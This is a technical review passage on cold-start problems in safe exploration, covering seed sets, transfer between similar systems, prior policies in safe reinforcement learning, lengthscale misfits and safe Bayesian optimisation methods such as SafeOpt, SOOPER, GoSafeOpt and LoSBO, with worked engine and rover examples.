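All of these methods depend on the source resembling the target, and for safety the resemblance matters most near the limit. Suppose the load x runs from 0 to 1, and the old engine's safety function is 2(0.6 − x), so it is safe up to a load of 0.6. The new engine overheats at a slightly lower load. Its safety function is 2(0.5 − x), so it is safe only up to 0.5. By most standards these engines are very similar, since their safety functions are perfectly correlated and differ by 0.2 at every load.

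Without measurements from the new engine, the hierarchical GP certifies every load up to 0.6 − βτ/2. The table shows this limit for β = 1.645.

| Assumed standard deviation τ of the difference | Certified loads | Result on the new engine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Up to 0.559 | Loads from 0.5 to 0.559 are unsafe |
| 0.12 | Up to 0.501 | The certified edge is almost exactly at the limit |
| 0.20 | Up to 0.436 | All certified loads are safe |

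With τ = 0.05, about a tenth of the certified range is unsafe. That tenth lies at the edge, where exploration tends to go.

One seed measurement on the new engine can correct this if the difference between the engines varies slowly with load. Suppose the engineer measures 0.8 at a load of 0.1, with a noise standard deviation of 0.01, and the old engine gave 1.0 at that load. If the model treats the difference as constant, it lowers its predictions at every load, and with τ = 0.05 the certified range now ends at 0.496. If the difference instead has a lengthscale of 0.1, its correlation between loads of 0.1 and 0.5 is about 0.0003. The seed then barely changes the predictions near the limit, and the range still ends at 0.559.

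The worst case is a pair of engines that behave identically at low loads and differ only near the limit, perhaps because the new engine's cooling system reaches its capacity earlier. An expert who chooses seeds at low loads will measure no difference between them. The fitted τ then shrinks, and each additional low-load seed reduces the model's uncertainty about a boundary that is wrong. To test a source properly, the engineer would have to compare the engines near the limit, where trials are most dangerous.

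More simulations can't remove this error. Zhou and colleagues (2021) prove that a safety classifier's error rate on the real system is at most the sum of

- its error rate in simulation;
- half of a measure of how differently the training states and the real states are distributed;
- the share of states that are safe in one system and unsafe in the other.

Better training data can reduce the first two terms but not the third. In the engine example, with loads spread evenly from 0 to 1, the third term is 0.1 no matter how many loads the engineer simulates. The bound also doesn't distinguish between calling an unsafe load safe and calling a safe load unsafe. If the old engine had overheated sooner than the new one, the third term would still be 0.1, but the engineer would only have left some safe loads unused. An engineer choosing among sources should therefore prefer one she has reason to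 believe is more fragile than the target.

### Starting points proposed by language models

A language model trained on text about many engines could suggest a first speed and load. *Evidence-Gated LLM Priors for Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) presents CALIPER, a layer that adds a language model's prior knowledge to the search for good trade-offs between several goals. The term "evidence-gated" suggests that evidence limits the influence of that knowledge. If that evidence has to come from the system itself, there is none to check the first suggestion.

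Like a seed named by an expert, a setting proposed by a language model comes without a safety margin or a tested failure rate. The model's stated confidence can't replace either unless someone has compared such statements with results on real systems. Ten answers from the same model aren't ten independent opinions, because they share whatever error the training text contains.

The engineer could measure how reliable the proposals are by requesting one for each of many engines whose limits she already knows. If at least 5% of proposals were unsafe, the chance of seeing 59 safe ones in a row would be below 5%. Safe proposals for all 59 engines would therefore support the usual tolerance of γ = 0.05 with 95% confidence, but only if the new engine comes from the same population, an assumption SaMBO also relies on. She could use the same 59 engines to test any fixed setting chosen in advance,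 such as idling at low load, equally well without a language model.

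## What takes the place of safe seed points in reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a prior policy usually takes the place of safe seed points. A policy is a rule that chooses an action for every state a system can be in, and reinforcement learning improves it through trial and reward. The prior policy is one that the user has before learning starts and assumes to be safe.

The engineer in the earlier examples could try one setting, stop the engine and try another. In reinforcement learning, each action moves the system into a new state, and the next action starts from there. A safe first state is therefore not enough. A car ten metres from a wall hasn't hit anything, but at 100 km/h it can't brake in time. The agent (the program that chooses the actions) must also be able to stay safe from its next state, or to get back to a state where it can.

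### The return requirement

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, the source of the Mars rover example, builds this condition into its algorithm, SafeMDP. A finite Markov decision process consists of a limited number of states, such as the squares of a map, and actions that lead from one to another. The rover knows which square each action leads to, but not which moves are safe. SafeMDP starts from a seed set S0 and adds a new state only if

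- the Lipschitz test, applied to a state in the current set, certifies the new state as safe;
- a single action leads to it from the current set;
- a path leads from it back to the current set, through states that have also passed the safety test.

The third condition is the return requirement. Suppose the rover, which may climb at most 0.47 metres per move but descend any distance, stands beside a hollow one metre deep. It can safely drive in but not straight back out. If a ramp on the far side rises in steps of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 metres, the rover can leave that way. SafeMDP lets it enter the hollow only after certifying that the climb up the ramp is safe.

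Every state in the seed set S0 must be safe, and the rover must be able to get from any of them to any other without leaving S0. This rules out a set of two safe squares on opposite sides of a crater. A single safe square is enough, as long as one of the available actions leaves the rover where it is.

The map in the experiment covers 120 by 70 metres, with a hill that the rover can't climb and a crater that it can't leave. The rover started on fairly flat ground, and each run lasted 525 iterations or until the first unsafe action. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area and attempted no unsafe action. Without the return requirement, the rover soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. With the return requirement but no safety test, it crossed the rim of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move. Random exploration also ended in an unsafe move.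 A version based on Schreiter and colleagues' method, which always measures the most uncertain safe move, stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

This test used one map, and the hyperparameters needed tuning to achieve both safety and satisfactory exploration. The outcome of each of the rover's actions was also known exactly. For a drone or a car on a slippery road, outcomes are uncertain, so a way back can't be planned square by square. A prior policy can be used instead because it prescribes an action wherever the system ends up.

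### When the prior policy takes over

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that explores until further exploration might exceed a cost budget, then switches to a prior policy. When the agent takes action aₜ in state sₜ, the system moves to f(sₜ, aₜ) plus noise, where f is unknown. Each step has a cost c of at least 0, and a policy is safe if its expected total cost per episode is at most the budget d. A discount factor η, slightly below 1, makes later costs count for less.

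This is a weaker guarantee than SafeMDP's, which covers every state the rover visits. If a crash costs 1, everything else costs 0, and d = 0.1, a policy that crashes in one episode out of ten counts as safe (ignoring the discount).

In each episode, SOOPER does the following.

1. It proposes an action a in the current state s.
2. It estimates the cost of taking that action once and following the prior policy from then on. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic.
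3. It adds the cost already incurred in the episode. If the total is below d, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise the prior policy chooses the action.
4. After the episode, it updates its model of f with the new data and trains a new exploring policy inside that model.

The pessimistic estimate in step 2 should ideally be the highest expected cost under any plausible model of f. Computing this is intractable, so Wendl and colleagues use the model's average prediction and charge extra for uncertainty:

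Q(s, a) = E[ Σₜ ηᵗ ( c(sₜ, aₜ) + λ‖σₙ(sₜ, aₜ)‖ ) ].

Here σₙ is the model's standard deviation after n episodes, and λ is the weight on that uncertainty. If λ is large enough, then with high probability Q is at least the true expected cost.

Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has incurred a cost of 4, and the discount has fallen to ηᵗ = 0.9. An action with Q = 6 gives a total of 4 + 5.4 = 9.4, so the agent may take it. An action with Q = 7 gives 10.3, which exceeds the budget, so the agent follows the prior policy instead. Every allowed action leaves enough of the budget to follow the prior policy afterwards. This is similar to the return requirement, except that the agent returns to the prior policy instead of a place.

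The rule also solves the problem of an empty certified set. If the model knows so little that no exploratory action passes, the prior policy runs for the whole episode, and its data improve the model. Wendl and colleagues require the prior policy to choose its actions with some randomness, so even these episodes show what happens when actions vary a little. (The policy must of course be safe with that randomness included.)

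A simulated episode in the model ends whenever the prior policy would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the prior policy would still earn. The agent therefore learns to avoid a takeover when it can safely earn more without one. It also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states, and the data collected there make later cost estimates less pessimistic.

### What the safety theorem assumes

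The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SOOPER stays within the budget in every episode. It assumes that

- the noise is normally distributed;
- the dynamics, reward and cost have known Lipschitz constants;
- each component of f has an RKHS norm below a known bound;
- the model's confidence intervals contain the true f in every episode;
- the prior policy stays within the budget under every model that the user considers possible before the first episode.

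It also specifies the price of uncertainty as

λ = C · η/(1 − η) · (1 + √p) · β/s,

where p is the number of state variables, s is the standard deviation of the noise, β is the confidence multiplier, and C is the larger of the maximum cost per step and a bound on the kernel. With C = 1, η = 0.99, p = 4, β = 3 and s = 0.1, λ is 8,910. A model uncertainty of only 0.001 then adds 8.9 to a step whose real cost is at most 1. At this price, the prior policy would do most of the driving until the model was extremely accurate.

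Wendl and colleagues describe two ways to obtain a prior policy. A user with a simulator can bound how far its predictions may be from reality, then train a policy that stays within the budget for every system inside that bound. A user with recorded data can fit a model to the data and train a policy with a penalty for leaving the recorded states and actions.

In five tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior policy under altered dynamics and then continued learning under the true ones. In all five, SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout learning, and its final performance matched or exceeded that of every competing method that also did so. In a separate navigation task, they trained the prior policy on 2 million recorded steps. Their training method produced policies that met the constraint, but anyone working with a dangerous machine would first have to collect those steps.

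They also tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres while making 60 control decisions per second. The prior policy came from a physics simulator. SOOPER met the cost limit throughout and, after training, earned about twice the prior policy's reward. The reported figures are averages over five runs, which is appropriate for a guarantee about expected cost but doesn't show that the car never touched a tyre.

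These experiments used an ensemble of neural networks instead of a GP and measured uncertainty by how much the networks' predictions differed. Wendl and colleagues found these uncertainty estimates reliable in practice, but the theorem requires confidence intervals that contain f, which an ensemble doesn't guarantee.

### A set of safe policies that never becomes empty

Vignola and colleagues choose one policy for the whole episode, without handing control back to a prior policy partway through. Their method, SBSRL, draws M possible versions of the dynamics from a GP and adjusts them after each episode to keep them within the model's confidence intervals. A policy is eligible only if its expected cost is at most d − κ in every version, where κ is a safety allowance.

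The allowance covers the difference between the real system and the closest of the M versions. If that version is within ζ of the true dynamics everywhere, then κ = ζ√p T²C/s is enough, where T is the number of steps per episode and C is now the maximum cost per step.

For its start, the method needs at least one policy whose expected cost is at most d − Δ under every system the user considers possible, for some positive margin Δ. Vignola and colleagues choose ζ so that κ is smaller than Δ. The prior policy then always remains eligible:

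1. The confidence intervals all contain the true dynamics, with high probability. Adjusting a version to fit them therefore never moves it outside the range of systems considered possible at the start.
2. The prior policy costs at most d − Δ on every system in that range, and so on every adjusted version.
3. Since κ < Δ, that cost is below the limit of d − κ.

StageOpt's declared seeds also stay in the safe set. They may lie exactly on the limit, whereas this argument fails if Δ = 0.

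A small margin makes the method computationally demanding. With two state variables, 100 steps per episode, C = 1, s = 0.1 and Δ = 1, ζ must be below 0.000007, and at least one of the M random versions would have to match the real dynamics that closely everywhere. The theorem's formula for M also depends on the RKHS bound B. With two state variables, B = 5 and δ = 0.05, it requires more than 200 billion versions, even before accounting for ζ. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and say that far fewer are enough in practice.

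In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, SBSRL with a GP met the safety constraint in every episode. A version that checked only the GP's mean prediction violated the constraint in both tasks. On a real race car like the one above, SBSRL used an ensemble of neural networks. Here too, the algorithm started from a dataset of real drives collected beforehand. Averaged over three runs, it earned more reward than the prior policy and remained safe, while checking only the average prediction led to higher collision costs.

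### A fine-tuned language model as the starting policy

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its responses. Here the model is the policy, and it is safe if its expected harmlessness scores are at or above given thresholds. The margin is the amount by which a score exceeds its threshold.

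Chen and colleagues assume that the user knows a starting model that satisfies every constraint with a margin of at least ν. They suggest using a supervised fine-tuned model, which has already been trained on example responses. Such a model is close to a seed point in the static case, with the model's parameters as the setting x and the margin as the safety value q(x).

The algorithm, ZO-LBPG, changes the parameters in small steps.

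1. People judge whether sampled responses are acceptable. The algorithm estimates each margin from their answers and takes a lower confidence bound.
2. It changes the parameters slightly in random directions, and people compare the resulting responses with the originals. This shows which changes make the model more helpful or more harmless.
3. It moves the parameters in a direction that increases helpfulness plus b times the sum of the logarithms of the margins. The logarithm drops without limit as a margin approaches zero, so the update pushes the model away from the threshold.
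4. It limits the step so that no margin can shrink by more than half.

The models tried in step 2 must also be safe, because people see their responses. The theorem covers both these models and the updated ones. It guarantees that the updated models keep every margin above b·1.5(ℓ/(18mL))^m, where m is the number of constraints. The constant L bounds how quickly any margin can change with the parameters, and ℓ, which is at most L, measures how effectively a change in the parameters can raise the margins that are close to zero. In the best case, ℓ = L, this floor is 0.083b with one constraint and 0.0000095b with three.

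Such small margins are hard to measure with yes-or-no answers. The main term in the required number of human judgements grows as 1/ε⁸, where ε is the accepted distance from the best safe policy, so halving ε multiplies that term by 256.

Chen and colleagues tested ZO-LBPG on the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using simulated judges and training only eight parameters. Over three runs of 300 iterations, the smallest estimated safety margin was 0.025, and none of the models tried during exploration was unsafe. Helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74. A competing method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its models had negative estimated margins. In an artificial problem with six states and three constraints, the corresponding figure for the competing method was 67–69%, while ZO-LBPG again had no violations.

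One run on the language model used about 79 million verdicts on whether a response was acceptable, with 1,024 responses per iteration and 256 judges for each response, in addition to the comparisons. No company could collect that many judgments from people for each training run. The constraint also applies to the average response, so a model with a positive margin can still produce a harmful response.

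### Learning fast enough to stay inside

*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) uses no prior policy. It assumes that the safe states are known, but not how the system responds to its controls. The safe states are those where a known function h(x) is at least zero. For a car following another, the paper uses h = distance − 1.8 × speed.

A safety filter normally keeps the system inside the safe set by blocking dangerous control inputs. Let h be a function that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. A simple filter accepts an input only if the model's lower confidence bound on the rate of change of h is at least −h + ε/2, with a small ε. The system can then approach the boundary, but only more slowly as it gets closer. With too little data, the confidence bounds are so wide that no input passes.

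Most methods switch to a backup controller at this point. Capone and colleagues instead apply the input with the highest upper confidence bound on the rate of change of h, the input most likely to be safe on an optimistic view. They hold it for a short interval Δt, measure how the system responded, update the GP and test the filter again. The system could leave the safe set meanwhile, so they count how many measurements the filter needs and how many they can take before the system could reach the boundary.

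1. They assume that in every state some input achieves a rate of at least −h + ε. The upper bound for the chosen input must therefore be at least that high, while its lower bound is no higher than −h + ε/2, or the filter would have accepted it.
2. The two bounds are at least ε/2 apart, so the model is still quite uncertain about this input. Measuring there removes a minimum amount of uncertainty.
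3. The kernel limits how much uncertainty there is to remove. After some number N of such measurements, the filter must have an acceptable input everywhere in the safe set.
4. The system starts with h at or above ε. Once h is below ε/2, any input that passes the filter makes it rise, so only exploratory inputs can bring it closer to zero. If h can fall by at most V per second, each one lowers it by at most VΔt.
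5. Getting from ε/2 to the boundary therefore takes roughly ε/(2VΔt) measurements or more. If Δt is short enough for this to exceed N, the filter works again before the system can leave.

With ε = 1, V = 10 and N = 1,000, the interval between measurements must be below 0.00005 seconds, which requires more than 20,000 measurements per second. (The theorem as printed requires Δt to be above a certain value, but its proof requires a short Δt.) N grows at least as fast as 1/ε², so a system with half the margin needs at least four times as many measurements in half the time.

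The method is consistent with the impossibility argument for first measurements. Its first input is safe because no input could take the system from its starting state to the boundary of the safe set within Δt. The user has to know this set, the maximum speed of change, a bound on the dynamics' RKHS norm, and that a sufficiently safe input exists in every state.

Capone and colleagues tested the method in simulations of a car and a quadrotor drone, taking 100,000 measurements per second, compared with 60 control decisions per second for the real race cars. The car's filter recovered after about six seconds and the drone's after about two, and neither system left its safe set in the runs shown. At lower sampling rates some runs failed, though fewer than with random exploratory inputs. Each simulation also started with ten data points for fitting the kernel's hyperparameters, which someone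 would have to collect without the filter on a real system.

### Who checks the starting policy?

Each of these methods relies on its user to establish that the starting point is safe. The table shows what the user must guarantee and where the starting point came from in the experiments.

| Method | What the user must guarantee | Source in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP | A connected set of safe states | Fairly flat ground on an existing map |
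| Wendl and colleagues | A policy within budget under every model considered possible | Simulators or recorded data |
| Vignola and colleagues, real car | The same, with a margin Δ | Recorded drives of the real car |
| Chen and colleagues | A policy with a margin ν on every constraint | A uniformly random policy and an existing language model |
| Capone and colleagues | A starting state well inside a known safe set | Simulated states inside that set |

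Checking a prior policy in a simulator has the same weakness as relying on data from an old engine. If the user underestimates the gap between the simulator and the real system, a policy may pass every simulated test and still exceed the budget on the real system. If she overestimates the gap, every policy may fail the tests.

Testing the policy on the real system instead would take many runs. Suppose each run gets a score of 1 if it ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, it takes about 600 independent runs to show with 95% confidence that the true crash rate is at most 0.05 above the observed one. These runs would be the first measurements on the system, made before anyone knew that the policy was safe. Language models are an easier case, because trained testers can judge thousands of responses before the public sees any.

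The best prior policy is often one that already runs the system. Its operator may have records of thousands of uneventful runs, made for other reasons and at a risk already accepted. But those records cover only the states that the policy visits on its own. SOOPER may hand control to the prior policy in a state that policy would never have entered, such as halfway through a skid. An early enough handover then depends on the learned model being uncertain enough about skids.

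## How does the first dataset limit what can be explored later?

The first dataset limits later exploration in two ways. Certification spreads outward from the seeds, so it does not reach safe settings that lie beyond an unsafe gap. And if the engineer uses the same few measurements to estimate the lengthscale and the noise, a bad estimate makes every later safety test too strict or too lax.

### The reachable safe set

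The reachable safe set contains every setting that an algorithm could certify by repeatedly expanding from its seeds. In *GoSafeOpt*, Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023) build it from the same expansion condition as StageOpt's theorem: a setting x′ certifies every x with q(x′) − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0, where ε is the chosen accuracy. Starting with the seed set S0, they add every setting certified this way and repeat until no new ones appear.

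Suppose the engineer varies only the speed x, from 0 to 1, and the engine vibrates dangerously at medium speeds. Its safety function is

q(x) = 0.75 − 5·min(|x − 0.25|, |x − 0.75|),

so it is safe from 0.1 to 0.4 and again from 0.6 to 0.9. It uses the least fuel at 0.75. The Lipschitz constant is 5, and ε is 0.05.

Her seed is 0.15, which has a safety value of 0.25. The first step certifies everything up to 0.15 + (0.25 − 0.05)/5 = 0.19. The next two steps extend this to 0.27 and 0.39, where the safety value has dropped to 0.05 and expansion stops. Expansion below the seed stops at 0.11. The reachable safe set therefore covers nearly all of the first interval and none of the second, which contains the best speed.

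More measurements can't change this. A setting at distance D from the edge of its interval has a safety value of at most L·D, because q falls to 0 at the edge. Its certificate therefore extends at most D and never crosses the edge. A gap of any width would stop the search, even one of 0.001.

Expansion can stop even when the safe region has no gap. If q dipped only to 0.03 at medium speeds, every speed between 0.1 and 0.9 would be safe, but expansion still could not cross the dip because 0.03 is less than ε.

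Sui and colleagues accounted for this in the original SafeOpt theory by guaranteeing convergence only to the best setting "reachable under safety constraints". Sukhija and colleagues add that SafeOpt can find the best setting at a later iteration only if it could already have found it from its seeds. An algorithm that certifies settings with the GP alone faces a somewhat less strict barrier, but its predictions become less certain with distance from the data, as the theorem on learning from a single system showed. Such an algorithm could certify the second interval using data from a similar engine or a second seed there.

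### Trying uncertified settings with a way back

SafeOpt treats a trial as a single event with a result at the end. Many trials take time, though, and someone watching the system can intervene before it breaks the limit. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses such interventions to search beyond the reachable safe set. Here, a setting x is a choice of controller parameters, and q(x) is the lowest safety value the system reaches during a run.

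1. Run SafeOpt from a fixed starting state.
2. Vary the starting state too, to learn from which states a certified controller can keep the system safe.
3. When neither step makes further progress, try a controller outside the certified set and monitor the state. If the state comes to the border of the region learned in step 2, switch to a backup controller that is safe from there.
4. If the run ends without a switch, add the new controller to the certified set and return to step 1.

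An interrupted run doesn't prove that the controller was unsafe. GoSafe therefore allows another attempt if it later learns to recover from more states.

Step 2 explores a grid over the state space, which is already difficult with more than three state variables. GoSafeOpt skips this step and instead records every state measured during a safe run, together with the controller used. That controller is a valid backup for each of these states because what happens next depends only on the current state and the controller, not on how the system got there.

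When GoSafeOpt tries an uncertified controller, it lets the run continue from state s only if some recorded state s′, with backup controller x′, satisfies

l(x′) ≥ L_s(‖s − s′‖ + Ξ).

Here l(x′) is the lower confidence bound on the backup's safety value at the recorded state x′, L_s limits how fast that value changes with the state, and Ξ is the farthest the system can move between two measurements. With l(x′) = 0.5, L_s = 2 and Ξ = 0.05, the system is allowed to move up to 0.2 from x′. It can then be at most 0.25 away by the next measurement, where the backup's safety value is still at least 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.

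### What the way back requires

Both methods need the usual seed set, confidence bounds and Lipschitz constants, and several further assumptions:

- The limit applies to the state at each moment, such as the distance to a wall. A budget for total cost, like SOOPER's, doesn't qualify, because the costs before and after a switch could each be acceptable and still exceed the budget together.
- The user knows L_s. GoSafeOpt also needs Ξ, while GoSafe's theory assumes continuous monitoring.
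- GoSafe requires a safety margin at the seeds. It rounds each state to a grid point at most μ away, so every seed must have a safety value above L_s·μ. With L_s = 2 and μ = 0.05, that is 0.1.

Like StageOpt, GoSafeOpt accepts seeds exactly on the limit, but these seeds help little with the wider search. GoSafeOpt interrupts every uncertified run at the start unless some certified controller has a lower bound of at least L_s·Ξ.

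The first dataset can still restrict what GoSafeOpt finds. GoSafeOpt is guaranteed to find the best controller if some controller in the same safe region as the best one keeps the system close to recorded states throughout a run, and if ordinary expansion leads from that controller to the best one. The guarantee can therefore hold when safe regions are far apart in controller parameters, provided this closeness in states exists. Sukhija and colleagues argue that good controllers tend to pass through states similar to those of other safe controllers. This overlap is less likely with a very cautious seed, such as their example of a controller that barely moves the robot, because it records only a few states near the start. Local exploration then has to record the others.

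Somebody must also be able to interrupt the trial. The engineer can cut the load while her engine is still heating up, but a doctor can't remove a dose after injecting it.

### How much the wider search gained

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a real Furuta pendulum, tuning two controller gains, each between 0 and 1. GoSafe spent 20 iterations on ordinary SafeOpt and 100 on learning backup states before searching more widely. The backup controller interrupted most of the runs that followed, but one eventually reached a second safe region. The best controller there was only slightly better than the best in the first region. The pole did not drop in any of the runs.

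They also tried expected improvement with constraints, which discourages unsafe trials without forbidding them. It found a similarly good controller after 28 iterations and 10 failures in one run, and after 18 iterations and 7 failures in another. On this pendulum, GoSafe needed well over a hundred more trials to avoid those failures.

The gain was larger for GoSafeOpt on a simulated robot arm with six state variables. A grid search over two controller parameters had shown two separate safe regions. In 20 runs of 200 iterations each, SafeOpt stayed in the region of its seeds and hardly improved on them, since they already included a controller close to the best in that region. GoSafeOpt found the other region and came within 0.007 of the best value from the grid search. On average, 99.9% of its trials were safe (about four unsafe trials in 4,000), against 100% for SafeOpt. The unsafe trials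 happened during ordinary local exploration, not while trying uncertified controllers, and Sukhija and colleagues suspect that SafeOpt would also have had some if it had started in the region GoSafeOpt found.

In a second simulation, with four controller parameters, neither method had an unsafe trial, while expected improvement with constraints averaged more than 15 unsafe trials per run. On the real arm, GoSafeOpt made 50 trials in each of three runs without a violation and found a better controller than a version of SafeOpt did. Nobody knows whether this problem had separate safe regions, so GoSafeOpt may have done better just by jumping ahead within one region.

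Global search also depends on earlier local exploration. In a one-dimensional example with two safe regions, Sukhija and colleagues varied the number of local trials before each attempted jump. The algorithm improved faster with five trials than with ten because it found the better region sooner, but with only one it could get stuck at a poor setting.

### What a few clustered points say about the lengthscale

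Even within one safe region, the search depends on the GP's lengthscale and noise level, which engineers often fit to the initial data. Seed points that an expert places close together for safety contain very little information about either.

Suppose the engineer measures two speeds 0.02 apart, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 and a prior variance of 1. If the lengthscale is 0.2, the two results differ with a standard deviation of 0.173. If it is 0.4, the figure is 0.150. To tell these apart reliably, she would need about 150 independent pairs. (This allows a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the longer lengthscale and a 20% chance of missing the shorter one.)

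She also has to separate the lengthscale from the noise. A lengthscale of 0.4 with noise of 0.117 produces the same spread as a lengthscale of 0.2 with noise of 0.1. Repeating one speed many times would let her estimate only the noise. To estimate the lengthscale, she needs to try speeds that are farther apart, which is riskier.

The fitted lengthscale can also be too long. When the variance and noise are held fixed, three nearly equal measurements are most probable under the longest lengthscale available, so a cluster of safe trials with similar results favours a model that extrapolates too far.

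### A lengthscale at twice its true value

The engine with two safe intervals shows the effect such a mistake can have. Its slopes of 5 are typical of functions drawn from a GP with variance 1 and a lengthscale of 0.2. Suppose the engineer has measured 0.75 at a speed of 0.25, again with noise of 0.1, and accepts a 5% chance that a setting is unsafe.

| Assumed lengthscale | Certified radius | Certified speeds | Safe on this engine? |
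|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.084 | 0.166 to 0.334 | All |
| 0.4 | 0.168 | 0.082 to 0.418 | Not below 0.1 or above 0.4 |

With the longer lengthscale, about 11% of the certified range is unsafe. An algorithm that picks the most uncertain certified speed would pick the edge of that range, where the true safety value is −0.09, and so would break the limit on the first trial it chose.

The effect isn't specific to this function. If the measurement is 1 and the true lengthscale is 0.2, a setting at the edge of the range certified with a lengthscale of 0.4 has a 26% chance of being unsafe instead of the intended 5%.

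### Confidence bounds in theory and in practice

A correct lengthscale isn't enough if the confidence multiplier β is too small. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, all known implementations of SafeOpt and its variants had used heuristics such as a constant β. GoSafe uses 3, and GoSafeOpt uses up to 4. According to the paper, these heuristics lose the theoretical guarantees, and users can't find a suitable constant by trial and error when even the first trials must be safe.

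To see how often β = 2 fails, the researchers generated 100 functions with an RKHS norm of 10 and 10,000 datasets for each. In 27% of cases on average, the true function left the band of two standard deviations somewhere. The share varied greatly between functions. Leaving the band doesn't always cause an unsafe trial, so they also ran the algorithms 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, starting from two safe points.

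| Algorithm | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation | Same, for the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, valid formula for β, norm set too low (2.5) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, valid formula for β, correct norm (10) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, valid formula for β, norm set too high (20) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
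| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

SafeOpt was safe with the correct norm, but almost a third of the runs could not start, even with two safe points, because the confidence intervals were too wide to justify any expansion. Doubling the norm as a precaution stopped more than two-thirds of the runs.

LoSBO avoids this conflict because its safety test uses only the Lipschitz constant L and the noise bound E. It uses the GP only to choose among the settings that pass the test. An engineer can therefore refit the lengthscale or change β during the search without affecting safety.

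For the engine above, with L = 5 and E = 0.2, a measurement of 0.75 certifies a radius of 0.11, whatever lengthscale she assumes. But if she sets L to 2.5, the radius doubles to 0.22 and the certified region again includes unsafe speeds. Halving L is as dangerous here as doubling the lengthscale. LoSBO can't cross the gap to the second interval either, because its test relies on the same Lipschitz bound.

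The zero violations in the table were to be expected, because the researchers calculated a slightly cautious L from each test function and set E to twice the true noise limit. LoSBO's good exploration under these conditions is more informative, since it has no theoretical guarantee of exploring well. The researchers suspect that it fails on some unusual functions.

They also tested a lengthscale four times too long, which produced the 12.57% of runs with violations mentioned earlier, in a version of SafeOpt that used the valid formula for β. (For the worst function, the paper reports 943 violations in 10,000 runs. That is below the average over all functions, so the two figures can't both be right as printed.)

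### Choosing the parameters beforehand

An engineer can avoid a bad fit by fixing the lengthscale and noise before the first trial and never refitting them, so a few uneventful measurements can't increase the lengthscale. But an expert then has to supply these values, which are harder to judge than a safe speed. Someone who has run similar engines for years may know that idling is safe but have no idea what the safety function's lengthscale is.

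Choosing a deliberately short lengthscale is cautious but slows exploration. Baumann and colleagues used 0.01 for gains between 0 and 1, but used 0.1 for the method that tolerated failures so that it could explore faster. In the tests of LoSBO and SafeOpt, both performed worse with a lengthscale one-fifth of the true value than with one four times the true value.

Sukhija and colleagues used a simulator to narrow down the parameters, then adjusted most of them in controlled, safe experiments on the real arm. They concede that the assumptions behind such methods are hard to verify, but point to many applications that have been safe and successful. Their approach is sensible when a good simulator exists, but the adjustment still requires safe settings on the real arm. Any trials it takes are part of the work of getting started, even if the reported 50 iterations don't include them.

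The Lipschitz constant has the advantage of describing something an engineer may know, such as how many degrees the temperature can rise per unit of load. Estimating it from trials on the new system brings back the cold-start problem, because those trials must already be safe.

### A poor start in a mobile network

In a mobile network, bad starting settings and cautious parameters can together trap the search. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* deals with tuning an antenna's tilt and the horizontal width of its beam. The safety limit is a minimum number of users with an acceptable signal. Evaluating a new setting can take a day, so operators can run only a few trials. They usually start from settings that experience has shown to be safe, but these may be far from the best ones.

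According to the paper that proposes the CoSBO algorithm, a search with a poor seed set and a conservative exploration parameter may never leave the area around the seeds, and will then settle on the best setting there. CoSBO addresses this by adding ten data points from a similar antenna before the search begins. In one example, these points created three separate certified regions, and the search explored all of them. An ordinary search from one seed would have had to cross the gaps between them.

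In the main experiments, the search was delayed rather than permanently trapped. The experiments covered 15 simulated networks with ten random safe starting points each, and each search ran for 60 iterations. For tilt, CoSBO reached the best value about seven iterations earlier than SafeOpt-MC, the version of SafeOpt for several constraints. That could save a week in a live network. SafeOpt-MC also reached that value on average, but an average over 150 searches could hide some that stayed stuck, and the paper doesn't report how many did. When the additional data came from the least similar antennas, CoSBO did about as well as SafeOpt-MC.

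A further test raised the lengthscale from 1 to 4. The longer lengthscale suited tilt, whose effect on performance is smooth, but slightly worsened the results for beam width, whose effect varies more. According to the paper, it also increases the risk of choosing unsafe settings because it widens the region certified as safe. To choose the right lengthscale for each parameter, an operator would have to know before the first trial how smoothly performance varies with that parameter.

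## What happens when the initial data are unsafe or the initialisation budget runs out?

A cold start can fail in four ways: a seed turns out to be unsafe, a seed looks safe only because of noise, the seeds are safe but the model certifies nothing, or the budget runs out before the engineer has enough safe points. Most safety theorems assume that none of this happens. The best response and how much of the guarantee still holds both depend on which failure occurred.

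### A seed turns out to be unsafe

Suppose an expert names five seeds for the engine, and the first one measures −0.5 with little noise. The seeds are then no longer guaranteed to be safe, because the theorems for SafeOpt and StageOpt assume that they are. Later trials may still be guaranteed safe, depending on how the algorithm uses the seeds.

If the safety test relies only on the GP and its data, an unsafe measurement is as valid as a safe one. It lowers the GP's predictions nearby, and the limit on each later trial's failure probability still holds if the GP model is correct.

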